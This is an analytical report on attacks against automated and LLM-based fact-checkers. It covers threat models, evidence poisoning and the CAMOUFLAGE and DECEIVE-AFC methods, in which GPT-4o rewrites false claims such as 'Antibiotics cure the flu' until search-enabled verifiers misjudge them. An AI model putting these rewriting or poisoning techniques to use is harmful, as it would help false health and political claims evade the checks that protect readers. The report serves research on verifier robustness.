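# Threat models for attackers with partial control over claim phrasing and verification

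## How automated fact-checking works and what an attacker can control

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual claims, gather evidence about them and judge whether they are true. It began as an aid to journalists who do this work by hand, and general-purpose chatbots with web search now do it for anyone who asks. In this field, a *claim* is a short factual assertion that someone can check against evidence. The *verifier* is whatever judges the claim, usually a program but sometimes a person or a crowd of volunteers.

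An unfavorable verdict can reduce a false claim's audience, so people who profit from false claims have a reason to attack the verifier. Most research on such attacks assumes that the verifier judges the exact sentence the attacker wrote. Outside the laboratory, the wording may change before the verifier judges it. Other people shorten, translate and retell claims, users ask chatbots about them in their own words, and many verifiers restate what they receive before they search. The value of an attack depends on how much of this process the attacker controls.

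### One claim through the pipeline

The claim "Antibiotics cure the flu" is false because antibiotics act on bacteria, and the flu is caused by a virus. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the attack literature, describes four stages in which a typical system would check such a claim.

The first step is claim detection, in which the program goes through a stream of posts and picks out sentences that are both checkable and consequential. "Antibiotics cure the flu" meets both criteria, because it can be checked and a reader who acts on it may take drugs that won't help. The program should skip "I hate having the flu" because it contains nothing to check.

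Next the program retrieves evidence from the web or a fixed collection of documents. It might find a health agency's page on influenza and a forum thread whose author felt better after taking amoxicillin. The program's accuracy depends heavily on what it retrieves. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 under three conditions on the same 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. The model got 87.3% right with evidence chosen by human annotators, 81.0% with no evidence, and 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search. The sample is small and the keyword search was much cruder than a commercial search engine, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 40 points from the no-evidence condition. An attacker who can corrupt the evidence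 therefore does not need to out-argue a strong model.

In the third stage, verdict prediction, the program compares the claim with the evidence and picks a label. The usual labels are Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information, and some systems add a fourth for conflicting evidence. The flu claim should be labeled Refuted.

Some systems then write a justification for the verdict. In 2026, CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software, added a task in which programs write the whole article that a fact-checker would publish, with citations (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026). Models can still introduce errors at this stage. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard of hallucination rates, which measure how often models add claims that the document in front of them does not support. The rates for the latest models from Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI ranged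 from 6.5% to 19.2%. A justification also shows an attacker which evidence decided the verdict. Liu and colleagues describe an attack, Fact2Fiction, that mines justifications for this information.

Newer systems run these stages together. In *OpenFC*, by Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), one small language model chooses at every step whether to search again, open a page or stop and give a verdict. It makes about nine searches and page visits per claim. The system writes the search queries itself, so the person making the claim does not word them.

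### How good it is in late 2026, and who uses it

Wang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AVeriTeC, where it scored 77.0% with web search and 53.4% without. They blocked published fact-checks for agents that used their own search tool, but GPT-5.4 used OpenAI's, so it may have found some answers in those fact-checks. However, OpenAI has since released stronger models. Scores are higher in narrower fields. *SciTrue* (2026) reports 96.2 out of 100 on pairs of scientific claims, on development data, with a group of models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes an agent that checked 82 new photo posts from X overnight, unattended. Caulfield built the agent and praises it, but still writes that the output "requires human validation".

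Professional fact-checkers also disagree, which limits what such scores can mean. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a comparison on 188 posts in which the chatbot Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. An attack can count as a success only on claims whose correct verdict is not in dispute.

AI tools are very widely used to find and check information. The same paper cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests for fact-checks to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports survey results from up to nine countries: 51% of respondents use AI chatbots weekly, and 57% had seen AI-generated answers in a search engine within the past week. Only 18% had asked a chatbot factual questions, but three quarters of those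 who do trust the answers. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that 53.3% of the 137 fact-checking organisations that answered its questions about AI had AI tools in their workflows. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier, and 73% expect AI to stay in a supporting role.

### The parts of a threat model

A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, and can and cannot change. For example, an attacker might sell antibiotics online without requiring a prescription and want the flu claim to spread.

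The seller's goal is *evasion*, in which a false claim passes as true. In *sabotage*, a true claim gets marked false. For example, an attacker could try to make a verifier reject the sentence "Antibiotics do not work against flu viruses", which would discredit sound advice and perhaps the verifier too. An attacker may also aim only for a verdict of Not Enough Information, so that no warning appears.

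Studies often don't distinguish between these goals. Of the 38 attacks on claims that Liu and colleagues summarize, 21 have no intended direction, so any wrong verdict counts as a success. The usual measure, the *attack success rate* (ASR), is the share of initially correct verdicts that an attack turns wrong, so it can mix evasion with sabotage. One attack in the survey, which works trigger words into a claim, was particularly effective at turning Supported into Refuted, which does not help the seller.

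The second part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. A *black-box attacker* sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its internals, while a white-box attacker can inspect the model. Most claim attacks in the survey need only black-box access, which is realistic because companies let the public query their verifiers but keep the models private. Black-box attackers differ in how much output they see, from a bare "true" or "false" to a confidence score with a page of reasoning. They also differ in their *query budget*, the number of tries they get, which may be ten or ten thousand. An attacker with no tries may practise on a *surrogate*, a substitute system, and hope that the attacks that work there also work on the target.

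Capability covers what the attacker can alter, such as the wording of a post, some web pages, or a few of the votes in a crowd. *Wording control*, the capability that matters most below, is the degree to which the attacker decides the exact text that reaches the verifier. Constraints are what the attacker cannot do or change, along with the resources an attack requires. For example, the seller cannot edit the health agency's website, and cannot post gibberish because customers have to understand the claim.

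An attacker's knowledge of the verifier does not determine their capability to control a claim's wording. A black-box attacker can have complete control, while an attacker with full access to the verifier's model weights can have none if other people submit the claim in their own words. For each attack, Liu and colleagues record what access its developers had to the retrieval model and the verdict model, but not whether the text would reach either model unchanged.

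### Who controls each step

A little notation keeps the steps apart. The attacker writes a text *x*. Other people turn it into *T*(*x*), where *T* stands for *transmission*: quoting, editing, translation, retelling and everything else that happens between author and verifier. The verifier reads what arrives as *N*(*T*(*x*)), where *N* stands for *interpretation*: its own restatement of the claim, its division of the claim into parts and its search queries. It then retrieves evidence *E* and returns a verdict:

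verdict = *V*(*N*(*T*(*x*)), *E*)

*V* is the judging step. *E* depends partly on what anyone has put on the web and partly on *N*(*T*(*x*)), because the queries determine which pages come back.

| Step | The flu claim | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | The seller posts "Antibiotics cure the flu." | The attacker |
| *T*(*x*) | A customer tells friends, "Amoxicillin gets rid of flu in a day." | Whoever passes the claim on, or asks a chatbot about it |
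| *N*(*T*(*x*)) | The verifier restates this as "Amoxicillin cures influenza" and searches for trials. | The verifier's operator and its model |
| *E* | The search returns a health agency's page and a forum thread. | The search engine and the owners of the pages; the attacker only through pages that the attacker can write or edit |
| Verdict | Refuted | The model, fact-checker or crowd; the attacker only by being one of the raters |

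The seller fully controls only the first row. Another attacker may not control even that. For example, someone who plants false web pages and waits for strangers to ask questions can influence *E* but not *x*.

One more condition has to hold before an attack counts. Human readers must still receive the false claim, and what they read is *T*(*x*). Suppose the seller softens the post to "Doctors sometimes give antibiotics to people with flu." A verifier will pass it, and rightly, since some flu patients also catch bacterial infections. The verifier has made no error, and the claim that antibiotics cure flu has gone missing along the way. (Whether a reworded claim still makes the same assertion is often hard to settle, and researchers have built separate tests for it.)

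An attack can also meet the condition when the verdict is correct for the verifier's restatement, *N*(*T*(*x*)). Suppose the post keeps its false claim, but the restatement includes only the harmless sentence about doctors, and the verdict comes back "true". Readers see that verdict next to a post that says antibiotics cure the flu, so the attack has worked. For sabotage, readers must still receive the true claim, with a "false" label on it.

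Liu and colleagues likewise hold that an effective attack must keep the claim fluent and its correct label unchanged. They add that researchers have hardly studied whether human readers notice these attacks. Many attacks that fool a program might immediately look odd to a person.

### Three families of attack

Liu and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker manipulates.

*Claim attacks* change *x* and leave the evidence unchanged. Some edit characters or words by swapping letters, replacing a name with a vague description, or substituting look-alike symbols that people read easily but programs do not. Others generate a new sentence, such as one that combines facts from several articles, so that the verifier has to find them all. Some claim attacks target the verdict directly, while others target retrieval, because a verifier cannot refute a claim if it never finds the right page.

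*Evidence attacks* change *E* and leave the claim alone. The seller might publish pages that report miraculous recoveries or, on a page they can edit, delete the sentence that says antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Adding or altering documents that a verifier may retrieve is called *evidence poisoning*. In a 2022 experiment covered by the survey, Du and colleagues added machine-written articles to the collection that a verifier searched, and the verifier's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 29.0%.

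*Claim-evidence pair attacks* supply both the claim and the evidence. They are useful mainly for testing benchmarks, because hardly any attacker outside a laboratory controls a claim and all of its evidence, but they do expose a real weakness. The best-known benchmark, FEVER, contains false claims with telltale phrases such as "did not", so a model can learn to guess the verdict from the claim's phrasing and ignore the evidence. In 2019 Schuster and colleagues wrote new pairs in which claim and evidence stood in the same relation but the facts were reversed. For the flu claim, such a pair would put "Antibiotics cure the flu" next to an invented passage reporting that they do. The right label given that passage is Supported, but a model that relies on how the claim sounds will answer Refuted. One system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.

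The survey counts 53 attacks: 38 on claims, 13 on evidence and 2 on pairs. Existing defences address 10 of the claim attacks, 2 of the evidence attacks and 1 of the pair attacks, or 13 in total. These counts do not measure how dangerous the attacks are. Seventeen of the 38 claim attacks are small edits, such as typos and doubled words, from a single benchmark, FactEval. The count of defended attacks is, if anything, too high. Three of the ten claim attacks are included because a training method aimed at dataset bias also improved accuracy on such claims by around ten points. The survey also lists an attack that links events in time across several articles as having a defence, but later includes it among those that "remain unsolved".

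### Why most claim attacks assume perfect delivery

Most claim attacks assume that *T*(*x*) = *x* and *N*(*x*) = *x*, meaning that nobody rewords the claim before it reaches the verifier, and the verifier judges it as written. This is partly because most studies test on FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims produced by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Nobody has ever retold these claims to an audience, and an attack on FEVER only replaces one line in a file with another, so transmission never comes up. Interpretation rarely came up either while verifiers did little more to a claim than extract search terms.

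The assumption also makes experiments easier to interpret, because if nothing else changes, a wrong verdict must come from the wording. Attack programs also rely on it when they try one wording, check the verdict and adjust. If the claim arrives in a different form each time, that feedback becomes noisy, and a single success rate no longer describes the attack.

*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) presents a claim attack on search-enabled verifiers and argues that such attacks are realistic because they work purely through user queries, so anyone can mount one. Evidence and pair attacks, it argues, often need strong control over sources or over how a benchmark is built, which is hard to get when a verifier searches the open web. The paper is right about access, but the attacker it describes is the user, who is also the person reading the verdict. To mislead anyone else, the verdict has to reach them together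 with the false claim.

Sometimes the attacker's phrasing reaches the fact-checker almost unchanged. *Fact-check?* describes how X users who doubt a post tag Grok underneath it and ask whether it is true, and the bot answers in public, typically within seconds. Grok can read the attacker's post as written, so *T* changes little, although Grok still determines *N*. But when someone hears the flu claim from a relative and later asks a chatbot whether amoxicillin is worth taking, none of the attacker's phrasing is left.

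Success rates under perfect delivery are probably a worst case for some attacks, since swapped letters and look-alike symbols disappear as soon as anyone retypes the sentence. But retelling can also make a false claim harder to catch. One attack in the survey by Liu and colleagues rephrases claims in casual language. One retriever found 90% of the documents it needed for the original FEVER claims but 72.2% for the casual versions, and the accuracy of the verifier that depended on it fell from 67.5% to 53.2%. People often rephrase claims casually without an attacker's prompting, so a verifier that catches a false claim in the seller's wording may miss it when a customer repeats it.

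## CAMOUFLAGE: ten queries and only true-or-false answers

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) studies an attacker who submits claims directly to a fact-checking service. Nobody rewords a claim before the verifier sees it, so the attacker has complete control over the wording, and *T*(*x*) = *x*. The attacker learns little from each attempt because the verifier returns only "true" or "false", without a confidence score or an explanation. The attacker may test at most ten wordings of each claim.

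In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) report the same experiment and success rates, and add costs, confidence intervals and a longer list of limitations. They also state explicitly that the attacker knows whether the original claim is true. This assumption fits the antibiotics seller, who knows the flu claim is false, but not people who believe what they post.

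An attack succeeds if the verifier misclassifies a rewritten claim that reads naturally and means the same as the original. This definition covers both evasion and sabotage.

### How the attack learns from a one-word answer

The attack uses OpenAI's model GPT-4o in two roles. One instance rewrites the claim, and a program then checks the rewrite and sends it to the verifier. If the rewrite passes every check and the verdict is wrong, the attack stops. Otherwise, a second instance reads the record of earlier attempts, diagnoses the failure and writes new instructions for the first. The second instance asks for wording closer to the original if the meaning drifted too far, or for more ambiguity if the meaning was preserved but the verdict didn't change. A rewrite that changes the verdict but narrowly fails a check becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

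Older attacks change one word at a time and use the verifier's confidence to guide their edits. A drop from 90% to 60% shows that an edit helped, but two "false" verdicts in a row don't show which wording came closer to changing the verdict. GPT-4o can work without confidence scores because it rewrites the whole sentence at once and is already good at recognizing which phrasings mean roughly the same thing.

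Every rewrite has to pass four checks:

- A language model called MPNet converts both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their overall meaning. The similarity between the lists must be at least 0.61.
- BERTScore, which compares the two texts piece by piece, must be at least 0.77.
- GPT-4o must agree that the core claim is unchanged.
- The smaller GPT-4o-mini must judge the text grammatical and readable.

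Bethany and Chiang set the two thresholds using three graduate students' judgments of 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. Combined with the two GPT checks, the values they chose blocked every rewrite the students had rejected, but also many the students had accepted. The students agreed perfectly about readability but less well about meaning, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.610, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

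The clean result on those 200 pairs probably doesn't hold for the successful attacks. The attack keeps only rewrites that pass the checks and change the verdict. A rewrite that passes with an altered meaning is more likely to change the verdict, and the new verdict may even be correct, so faulty rewrites should be more common among the successes than in the calibration sample. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that nobody rated the successful rewrites.

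Some published examples look faulty. In one, the original claim is that unnamed people are passing the flu off as COVID-19, and the rewrite is that there is a narrative to this effect. That narrative exists, so a verifier that answers "true" is correct. Another rewrite, that Harvard's endowment pays no tax, keeps the original's false assertion and mainly rearranges the sentence. *AtomEval* (2026) develops *validity-aware* success rates, which count only rewrites that keep the original's false assertion.

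### Four verifiers and 500 political claims

The claims come from LIAR-New, a dataset of 1,957 statements checked by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) and marked each statement as possible, hard or impossible to check without further context. Bethany and Chiang dropped the impossible ones, reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to true and false, and drew 500 claims at random.

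They attacked four systems:

- *ICL*, short for in-context learning, searches Google and gives the results to the open model Qwen2-VL-72B along with some worked examples.
- *Verifact* is a version of the system that Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, designed. GPT-4o-mini writes its own search queries, and the search tool never receives the original claim.
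- *ClaimBuster*, one of the earliest automated fact-checkers, finds evidence by matching keywords.
- *Perplexity* is a commercial service that searches the web. The attack targeted Sonar, its fastest and cheapest model.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of attack. The last column combines the full version's rate with the system's initial accuracy.

| System | Correct before attack | Best older attack | CAMOUFLAGE, fixed instructions | CAMOUFLAGE, full version | Correct after full attack |
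|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.20% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% | about 50% |
| Verifact | 82.40% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% | about 49% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.00% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% | about 2% |
| Perplexity | 86.20% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% | about 69% |

Under attack, Verifact and ICL are both right about half the time. Attack success rates make Verifact look less robust than ICL only because Verifact gave more correct verdicts before the attack.

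The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because about 85% of LIAR-New's claims are false. On a sample with the same proportions, a program that always answered "false" would be almost as accurate as Perplexity. The imbalance does make the attack results easier to interpret, because the reported accuracy and recall imply that false claims made up more than nine in ten of those the three newer systems initially got right. The attack success rates against these systems therefore mostly measure evasion, although neither paper reports false-to-true and true-to-false changes separately.

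Most of the success comes from rewording the claim and trying again. In the version with fixed instructions, GPT-4o gets up to ten tries but no advice from the second instance, and it achieves between 66% and 89% of the full attack's success rate on the three newer systems. The second instance helps most against ICL, adding about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 to 5 points against Verifact and Perplexity.

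Some of these successes may be luck. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Tian and colleagues ran each of their own experiments five times. If a verifier had an independent 2% chance of error on each try, ten tries would produce at least one wrong verdict 18% of the time, which is close to the full attack's rate against Perplexity. However, the older attacks' tiny success rates suggest that accidental changes are rare. Submitting each *unchanged* claim ten times would test this, but neither paper reports doing so.

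Bethany and colleagues give margins of error of 3.5 to 4.3 points for the newer systems. These are slightly too narrow because the researchers calculated them using 500 claims per system, but the success rates exclude claims the system initially got wrong. For ICL, that leaves 356 claims and a margin of nearly 5 points. The margins also don't account for the models' randomness, since the researchers ran the experiment only once.

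As of late 2026, attackers and verifiers both have much stronger models than any used in these experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current system would do.

### The 46.92% average

Bethany and Chiang's main result is an average success rate of 46.92%. They calculated the average correctly, but ClaimBuster contributes more than half of the total. Without it, the average is 30.21%.

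There is good reason to leave out the ClaimBuster result. ClaimBuster can answer "not enough information", and it often did so when given a rewritten claim. Bethany and Chiang counted this answer as an error because the claims are checkable. Counting it that way makes sense if the attacker only wants to avoid a warning label, but the answer does not label a false claim as true, and the papers don't report how many of ClaimBuster's failures were of each kind. Since a system that matches keywords can fail to find its evidence after almost any rewording, the 97.02% figure mainly measures how brittle that method is.

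Bethany and colleagues dropped the average in 2026. They now treat ClaimBuster as a legacy system and base their main conclusions on the other three.

### Why the older attacks did so badly

The four older attacks make small edits. CLARE and TextFooler change words, DeepWordBug changes characters, and TextBugger does both. All four need a confidence score to identify which edits are working, but the real verifiers don't return one. Bethany and Chiang therefore ran the attacks first on a surrogate, a small 2019 language model called RoBERTa, which they trained on an older collection of PolitiFact claims.

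The surrogate was a poor stand-in because it uses no evidence and can classify a claim only by its wording. Pelrine and colleagues got about 65% accuracy from the same kind of model on the older collection. On LIAR-New, a larger version was more accurate on claims that nobody could check without more context (76.2%) than on claims that were clear as they stood (71.9%). It was probably picking up patterns in how PolitiFact's true and false claims tend to be worded. There is no particular reason to expect an edit that disturbs those patterns to fool a system that looks the claim up.

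CAMOUFLAGE therefore had two advantages over the older attacks: it rewrote whole sentences, and it tested its attempts on the real target. Bethany and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the rewriting, because even the version with fixed instructions easily beat the older attacks. But that version also queried the real target, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two advantages. A fairer test would use word-level attacks that need only a verdict, several of which the paper cites but doesn't test.

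### What successful rewrites look like

The successful rewrites are 28% to 54% longer than the originals, which average 103 characters. They also use hedging words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often. They are harder to read, scoring around 40 on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, compared with 64 for the originals. That is roughly a change from eighth-grade to college level.

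Bethany and colleagues suggest that hedging and extra length interfere with the search for evidence, while complex sentences are harder to compare with plainly written sources. This is plausible, but both papers compare successful rewrites only with the originals. GPT-4o had instructions to add subtle complexity, so its failed rewrites may have been just as long and hedged. Success rates fell when the researchers simplified the rewrites before checking them, which is better evidence, though simplifying a sentence can undo many changes at once.

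The antibiotics seller wants customers to understand and repeat the post, and a long sentence full of qualifications makes both harder. Customers who do repeat it will probably drop the qualifications, so the next verifier will receive the plain claim again.

### How realistic is a budget of ten?

The field has no standard query budget. Liu and colleagues note that it lacks a shared evaluation framework that would fix such limits. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced the widely used BODEGA benchmark, sets no limit and instead records how many queries each attack makes, because real services differ so much.

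Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, tried to find a realistic number of queries. Some earlier attacks needed thousands per text, and a platform would probably block anyone who sent that many. They estimated from the help pages of social media scheduling tools that platforms accept 10 to 100 posts per user per day, and settled on 50 attempts.

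The best-performing attack depends on how many queries are allowed. Przybyła and colleagues' method, like CAMOUFLAGE, starts from rewrites by a language model. With a limit of 50 queries, its simpler version changed 64% of a fact-checking classifier's decisions, compared with 31% for an older word-replacement attack that used nearly all its queries. In their wider comparison, a method designed for unlimited queries had an advantage only at 250 queries. All these attacks received a numerical credibility score after each query, whereas CAMOUFLAGE uses fewer queries and receives only true-or-false answers. Przybyła and colleagues note that ordinary users would typically see only the decision, and say they kept the score partly so that criminals couldn't use their tool as it stands.

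Bethany and colleagues report that the full CAMOUFLAGE attack reaches 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four tries, at a total cost of $0.30 to $0.50 per claim. They predict that a larger budget would add less than 2 points. The 2025 paper, however, concludes from the same experiment that success might keep rising. Neither paper tests more than ten queries.

Whether ten queries is too many or too few depends on where the attacker tests wordings. Perplexity sells access to its models, so the seller could privately test far more than ten wordings and pay for each one. Testing on a social media platform is harder. Each attempt is a public post, so followers may see the failures, and repeated "false" labels could draw attention to the account. The platform may also take hours to check a post, or never check it, whereas every submission in the experiment got a verdict.

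Several of the other assumptions are quite realistic for someone who posts on a platform. The seller chooses the words, can afford the attack and can often see whether a post has a warning label.

But the seller usually can't choose which verifier a reader will consult. If the reader tags Grok, a rewrite tuned to fool Perplexity must also fool Grok to be of use. Bethany and colleagues did not test whether their rewrites transfer between verifiers.

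## DECEIVE-AFC: practising on a substitute fact-checker

An attacker who uses CAMOUFLAGE tests every wording on the real target. *DECEIVE-AFC* studies an attacker who practises on a surrogate verifier and submits only the finished claim to the real target. This attacker relies on the attack to *transfer*, meaning that a wording that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

This attacker can change the claim but not the evidence, the search engine or the verifier's model. The attacker needs no feedback from the target, not even a verdict, but sees the substitute fact-checker's verdicts and reasoning. As with CAMOUFLAGE, the verifier receives the claim exactly as the attacker wrote it, so *T*(*x*) = *x*.

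Any wrong verdict counts as a success, whether evasion or sabotage, provided that the rewrite keeps the factual content of the original claim and the verifier's justification looks plausible. An obviously confused justification would warn the reader.

### How the attack works

One instance of GPT-4o rewrites the claim. The surrogate, GPT-4o-search-preview, is an OpenAI model that searches the web before fact-checking the rewrite. A second instance of GPT-4o checks whether the verdict has changed and how far the justification has moved from the original one. The attacker can use the change in justification in place of the confidence scores that older attacks needed, because a rewrite can shift the surrogate's reasoning before it changes the verdict. A separate check tests whether the rewrite keeps the claim's meaning. If the attempt fails, a planning component decides whether to refine the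 same tactic or try a different one, for up to ten rounds. More rounds raise the success rate, but the gains shrink.

The tactics work through three mechanisms, one of which is disrupting the search. Rare synonyms, indirect references to people and organisations, irrelevant background and scattered keywords leave a claim understandable to readers but make search queries based on it less likely to find the right pages. The idea is older than search-enabled chatbots. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes two attacks from 2019, EntityLess and EntityLinking, that replace names with generic terms or uncommon aliases.

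How well this works depends on how the verifier writes its queries, and all three targets in the experiment write their own:

- *HiSS*, which Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, designed, splits a claim into smaller claims and asks itself questions about each. It searches only when the model is not confident of an answer, and reads only the top search snippet.
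- *LEMMA*, by Xuan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *LEMMA*, writes a short title for the post and puts "fake news" in front of it, to find pages that refute the claim. It also searches for answers to questions about doubtful details.
- *DEFAME*, by Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2024), in *DEFAME*, plans its searches and retrieves up to three pages for each web query. If the evidence is insufficient, it plans new searches, for up to three rounds.

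The attacker therefore controls *x* but only influences *N*(*x*). The model may replace a rare synonym with the ordinary word if it works out what the claim means before searching, but the synonym will end up in the query if the model copies the claim's phrasing. DEFAME relies heavily on its searches. Its accuracy on one dataset fell from 59.2% to 42.0% when Braun and colleagues removed web search, and to 47.7% when they allowed only one round.

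An attacker can also make the claim harder to reason about by adding nested clauses, double negatives, conditional phrasing or irrelevant true statements. Even if the verifier finds the right evidence, it will then struggle more to compare that evidence with the claim.

The remaining mechanism turns a one-step check into several steps. If a claim describes a drug and an illness without naming either, the verifier has to identify both before it can check whether one cures the other, and a mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict. The developers don't report separate success rates for the three mechanisms, so it is unclear from their experiment which one contributes most to the attack's success.

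### Results on 1,642 claims

The claims come from MOCHEG, a dataset built from claims on the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and introduced in *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation* (2022). The developers of DECEIVE-AFC used the test portion and dropped claims labeled Not Enough Information, which left 817 positive and 825 negative claims. Because the set is balanced, guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

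The last column of the table gives the best result from four simple attacks that misspell words or swap in look-alike characters.

| System | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | ASR | Best simple attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (surrogate) | 90.5% | 57.4% | 36.6% | not reported |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% | 8.9% |

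Under the attack, LEMMA and DEFAME do little better than guessing. LEMMA was already fragile, since replacing letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols achieved almost two thirds of DECEIVE-AFC's success rate against it.

These results also suggest that a surrogate should resemble the target. The older attacks in the CAMOUFLAGE experiment practised on a model that does not look anything up, and they barely affected the newer verifiers. DECEIVE-AFC practises on a system that searches the web, as its targets do. But it also rewrites whole sentences, which may explain part of its success.

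The success rates mix evasion with sabotage, but for the surrogate and HiSS the published precision and recall allow a rough separation. This assumes that "positive" claims are the true ones, as is usual:

| | True claims judged correctly, before and after | False claims judged correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 85% → 40% | 96% → 75% |
| HiSS | 71% → 60% | 83% → 64% |

The attack mainly sabotaged true claims on the surrogate, which lost about 53% of its correct verdicts on true claims and 22% on false ones. On HiSS the pattern reversed, with losses of about 15% on true claims and 23% on false ones. These are net losses, because some wrong verdicts may have become right. The antibiotics seller, who needs a false claim to pass, would therefore have done about as well against HiSS as against the surrogate, even though the attack's overall success rate was nearly halved.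 The same calculation isn't possible for LEMMA and DEFAME because their published precision and recall don't match their accuracy.

### Why some of the effect doesn't transfer

The attack succeeds a little over half as often against HiSS and against LEMMA as it does against the surrogate, and 86% as often against DEFAME. These success rates are calculated separately for each system. DECEIVE-AFC doesn't report how many of the rewrites that fooled the surrogate also fooled each target, which would measure transfer more directly.

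Part of the loss may come from the surrogate's reliance on published verdicts. Snopes and PolitiFact have already fact-checked the MOCHEG claims, and the developers acknowledge that GPT-4o-search-preview often finds those articles. They attribute its 90.5% accuracy to this and say that such a model should not serve as a standalone fact-checker in practice. A rewrite could then cause a wrong verdict just by keeping the surrogate from finding the published fact-check. That would also explain the heavy losses on true claims, if the surrogate tends to reject claims when it can't find confirmation.

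This weakness should matter less in a target that never relied on those articles. Zhang and Gao filter fact-checks out of HiSS's search results, and Braun and colleagues exclude major fact-checking sites from DEFAME's. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) also describes a test that excludes fact-checkers' pages and anything published after the relevant fact-check. But reliance on published fact-checks can't fully explain the losses. DEFAME has such a filter and still lost almost as much as the surrogate, while LEMMA searches for refutations and lost much less.

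The filter makes a test more realistic only when the claim is new. Health agencies and fact-checkers have addressed the antibiotics claim many times, and a real verifier should use their work. For a rumor that started this morning, there is nothing to look up, so a filtered test is closer to what the verifier would face.

The attack may have transferred best to DEFAME because of similarity between models. Braun and colleagues got their best results with GPT-4o, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for planted documents, which reached the target's top ten search results 72.8% of the time when the target's design most resembled the surrogate's, compared with an average of 64.7% across five targets. The DECEIVE-AFC experiment can't isolate this effect because it has only three targets, and each also searches differently.

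Some claims are also hard for many models at once. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, on facts that had recently changed. They then ran the same prompts, with saved search results, on a group of mostly different models. These models endorsed the false claim 27% of the time when Luna had endorsed it, and 16% of the time when Luna had not. No attacker was involved, so an attacker can probably gain something just by finding claims models already struggle with.

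Few studies have examined transfer attacks on text. Liu, Zhang and Xu (2026) note in *SEP-Attack* that existing methods often give weak results, and propose practising on several surrogates with varying weights. This might help an attacker avoid tactics that depend on a quirk of one system, such as its use of published verdicts.

### What the meaning check adds

The developers also ran the attack on the surrogate with the meaning checked only at the end, not during refinement. The share of verdicts that changed rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but the share that changed and passed the final check fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. If both rates use the same total, about 13% of the changed verdicts failed the final check when meaning was also checked during refinement, compared with 47% when it was not. Judged only by changed verdicts, the worse attack would have scored slightly higher.

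The final evaluation is less strict than the check during refinement. During refinement, a rewrite must score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original, and each sentence must follow from the other according to a second model. In the final evaluation, a similarity score of 0.7 is enough, and the two sentences only have to avoid contradicting each other.

The looser test can accept a rewrite that no longer makes the original claim. "Doctors sometimes give antibiotics to people with flu" does not contradict "Antibiotics cure the flu", but it doesn't assert the same thing either. It would fail the stricter test because the false claim does not follow from it, but it could pass the looser one if its similarity score was high enough. *AtomEval* is more demanding and requires the evidence to refute the rewrite for the same reason it refuted the original.

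People reviewed the rewrites that passed only the looser test, which should have removed some bad ones. But the developers don't report how many rewrites people reviewed, so it is unclear how much of the 36.6% depends on the reviewers' judgment.

The evidence on justifications is weaker. The new justification shared fewer words and phrases with the original when the attack succeeded than when it failed, and the developers conclude that the attack works mainly by diverting the verifier's reasoning. But a verifier that changes its verdict from "false" to "true" has to give a different explanation, whatever caused the change. The scores also measure only similarity, so human readers would have to judge whether the new explanations were convincing.

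### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI shut down GPT-4o-search-preview on July 23, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly. An attacker who relies on a commercial surrogate will likewise have to find a new one whenever its provider retires the old one.

The tests by Walters and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about newer models. With live web search, Luna got 97.5% of plain claim checks right, excluding those where it declined to decide. None of DECEIVE-AFC's targets started with accuracy that high, although the claims in the Walters tests were different and mostly simpler.

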